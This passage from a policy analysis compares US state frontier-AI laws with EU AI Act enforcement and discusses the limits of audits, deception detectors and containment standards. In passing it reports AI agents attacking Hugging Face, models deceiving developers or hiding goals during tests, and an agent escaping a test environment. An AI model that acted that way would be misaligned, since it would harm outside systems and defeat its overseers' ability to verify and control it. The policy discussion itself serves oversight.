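The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so states have written their own, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
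|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Large developers publish their safety plans |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| **Compulsory outside audit** | No | No |
| **Who can seek penalties** | The attorney general | The attorney general |
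| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Standards** | The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards | Similar to California |

The rule on standards gives NIST and ISO texts a modest legal role. A Californian developer must explain how it incorporates such standards into its framework, but the law does not require any particular one. If the developer says it follows a NIST text and then ignores it, the attorney general can act, because the law prohibits false statements about the framework and requires developers to follow what they publish.

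California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, though a separate rule covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into a dental clinic's booking system and nobody was hurt, the developer would often not have to report it.

Neither law gives the state a right to test a model before release. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of $20 billion in annual revenue, whereas the EU could take up to 3%. The state laws probably have more effect through publicity, and because courts can use companies' published promises as evidence.

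### What access cannot settle

#### Tests that may not prove much

Even an inspector with full legal powers needs a test that can check the safety claim in question. It is harder to show that a model has no hidden goal than to show that it can attack a network, because a model that hides its goal during the test behaves exactly like one that has none. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly require this harder kind of proof.

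Examining a model's internal activity may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors that read this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such detectors need access to the model's internals, which the Commission can demand and most outside evaluators cannot get. This strengthens the case for compulsory access, but even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections when deception is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a detector that catches 95% will flag nine or ten of them along with about 100 honest ones. Someone still has to work out which are deceptive, and Seth and Sankarapu consider these methods too immature to settle the question alone.

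#### Too few independent evaluators

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous twelve months. This rule is sensible, but the people who know frontier models best often learned about them by working for developers or testing models under contract.

The code of practice calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators, but exempts a company that cannot find qualified ones after a proper search, such as an open call lasting 20 working days. If evaluators are scarce, companies may therefore end up assessing themselves.

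In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, so nobody could currently carry out an audit at those levels even if a law required it.

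Three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November. Uuk reports that they said the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing power and test results. Forty safety staff can read ten companies' declarations but would struggle to repeat all their tests.

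#### Models that stay inside the company

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the act covers a model still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents.

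The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is easier to make when the developer's model is already on sale than when the developer has never released it.

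The act's introductory text leaves another gap by suggesting that the rules should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own research for a year and argue that the rules do not cover it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

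#### Slow procedure

Nearly five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, formal proceedings were planned but had not begun. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An investigation may therefore produce findings about models that customers no longer use.

Enforcement of other EU technology laws suggests that the AI Office is unlikely to act quickly. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta under the Digital Services Act in 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertising only in December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Some of the delay protects companies from mistakes by giving them time to see the evidence and answer it. The Commission could use its emergency powers to act faster on a dangerous model, but it would have to be confident enough to use them against an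 American company. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Do mandates freeze weak standards?

Opponents of compulsory rules argue that a law can lock in a poor standard. If following a standard gives companies legal protection, they have a reason to do only what it requires, even after the technology has changed. They also have more reason to lobby for a weak one while experts are drafting it. Brundage and colleagues support more auditing but also warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind changes in the industry.

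The EU's arrangement partly answers this objection. The act sets the general duty, and a code sets out the details, which the AI Office can have revised without asking the European Parliament to change the law. The AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years. That is slow for an industry in which a leading model may last only a few months, but the general duty still applies between reviews. A developer therefore cannot excuse a failure to address a new kind of attack simply by pointing out that the code does not mention it.

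Voluntary texts go out of date too, as the ETSI standard did on AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change. They also propose that a separate body supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Both ideas would help whether or not audits are compulsory.

The objection is stronger against harmonised standards than against the code, because the presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the Commission. Suppose a harmonised standard said a test environment was secure if it had no direct internet connection, and an agent then escaped through another company's software. The developer could say it had followed the standard, and the Commission would have to prove this was not enough. The Commission could reduce this risk by first requesting standards on well-understood matters, such as storing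 weights and controlling staff access, and leaving the containment of agents to the general duty until experts understand it better.
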